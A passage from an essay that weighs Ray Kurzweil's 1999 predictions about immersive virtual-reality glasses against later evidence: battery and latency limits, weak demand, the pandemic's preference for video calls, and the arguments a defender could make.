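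Less realism may also be enough to make people feel they are somewhere else. According to the 2025 review, this feeling, called the "place illusion", depends on whether people can look around, bend down and reach out as they normally would. They have it even though they know the place isn't real. Headsets can already produce it, so unconvincing pictures are probably not the main reason people leave them unused.

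A product that needs several technologies can't be built until the slowest of them is ready. Suppose glasses need ten times more computing for the same money and ten times more battery energy for the same weight. Computing would reach that level in about six years if it doubled every 21 months, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, while batteries improving by 5% a year would take 47 years. Engineers can make up part of the battery shortfall by making the chips more efficient, but a forecast based only on computing would be decades too early.

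Distance also imposes a limit. David Clark, one of the internet's pioneers, told Pew that a signal would always take about 100 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, so musicians on opposite coasts could never play together live. That is a little too pessimistic, because light in a glass fibre needs only about 40 milliseconds for the trip, and better routing could remove some of the remaining delay. But a signal through fibre from London to Sydney and back takes at least 170 milliseconds, and faster chips can't reduce that.

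Demand is another factor. Micah Altman, a social scientist at MIT, argued in the same canvassing that the main obstacles are psychological, social, political and economic. He cited the virtual-reality researcher Jeremy Bailenson, who thinks immersion is most valuable when the real experience would be rare, impossible, dangerous or expensive. Practising surgery and fighting a fire meet this standard, but reading e-mail does not.

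The pandemic was an unusually good test of these forecasts. In 2020 hundreds of millions of people had to meet at a distance, and by October they could buy a headset for $299. They overwhelmingly chose video calls, which worked on equipment they already had and let them drink coffee and take notes. Kurzweil was nearly right that most meetings would move online, but people didn't want to wear a device to attend them.

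### What a defender could answer

The simplest defence of Kurzweil is that his forecasts were early rather than wrong. This is plausible for sharp displays and for glasses that read to blind people, but weaker for immersive glasses. In 1999 he expected them within ten years, and after 27 years they have not arrived. Even a ten-year delay, which would double his estimate, does not account for this.

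A defender of the forecasts could also say that exponential growth is easy to miss. Kurzweil told SIGGRAPH that the early internet was growing exponentially throughout the 1980s, although the Web seemed to come out of nowhere in 1995. Sales of smart glasses have recently grown similarly fast. But the early internet gained users every year, whereas headsets lost buyers for three years. The growth in glasses sales is good evidence that people want a light device with an assistant in it, and much weaker evidence that they want to be immersed.

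A good part of Kurzweil's forecast about how people would live holds up under his own broad view of virtual reality. He told the conference that the telephone had already given people a form of it for a century, and that agreements made by telephone were real. On this view video calls count too, and people now work, see doctors and fall in love at a distance, much as he predicted. This suggests that people mostly wanted one another's company, and that full immersion was a smaller part of the appeal than he thought.

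The most ambitious defence is that AI will solve the remaining problems, since an AI that surpassed the best human engineers might design better lenses, batteries and nerve implants within a few years. That could happen, but surgeons would still have to test the implants on people. The forecast would also then depend on an intelligence explosion instead of the trends Kurzweil used to make it.

Kurzweil's list for 2029 includes nanobots that provide virtual reality from inside the brain, which looks almost impossible in three years. It also includes machines that create significant knowledge "with little or no human intervention". AI systems have come much closer to that, though people still choose most of the problems. Kurzweil drew both predictions from the same curves, which worked far better for machines that consist mostly of computing than for those people have to wear.
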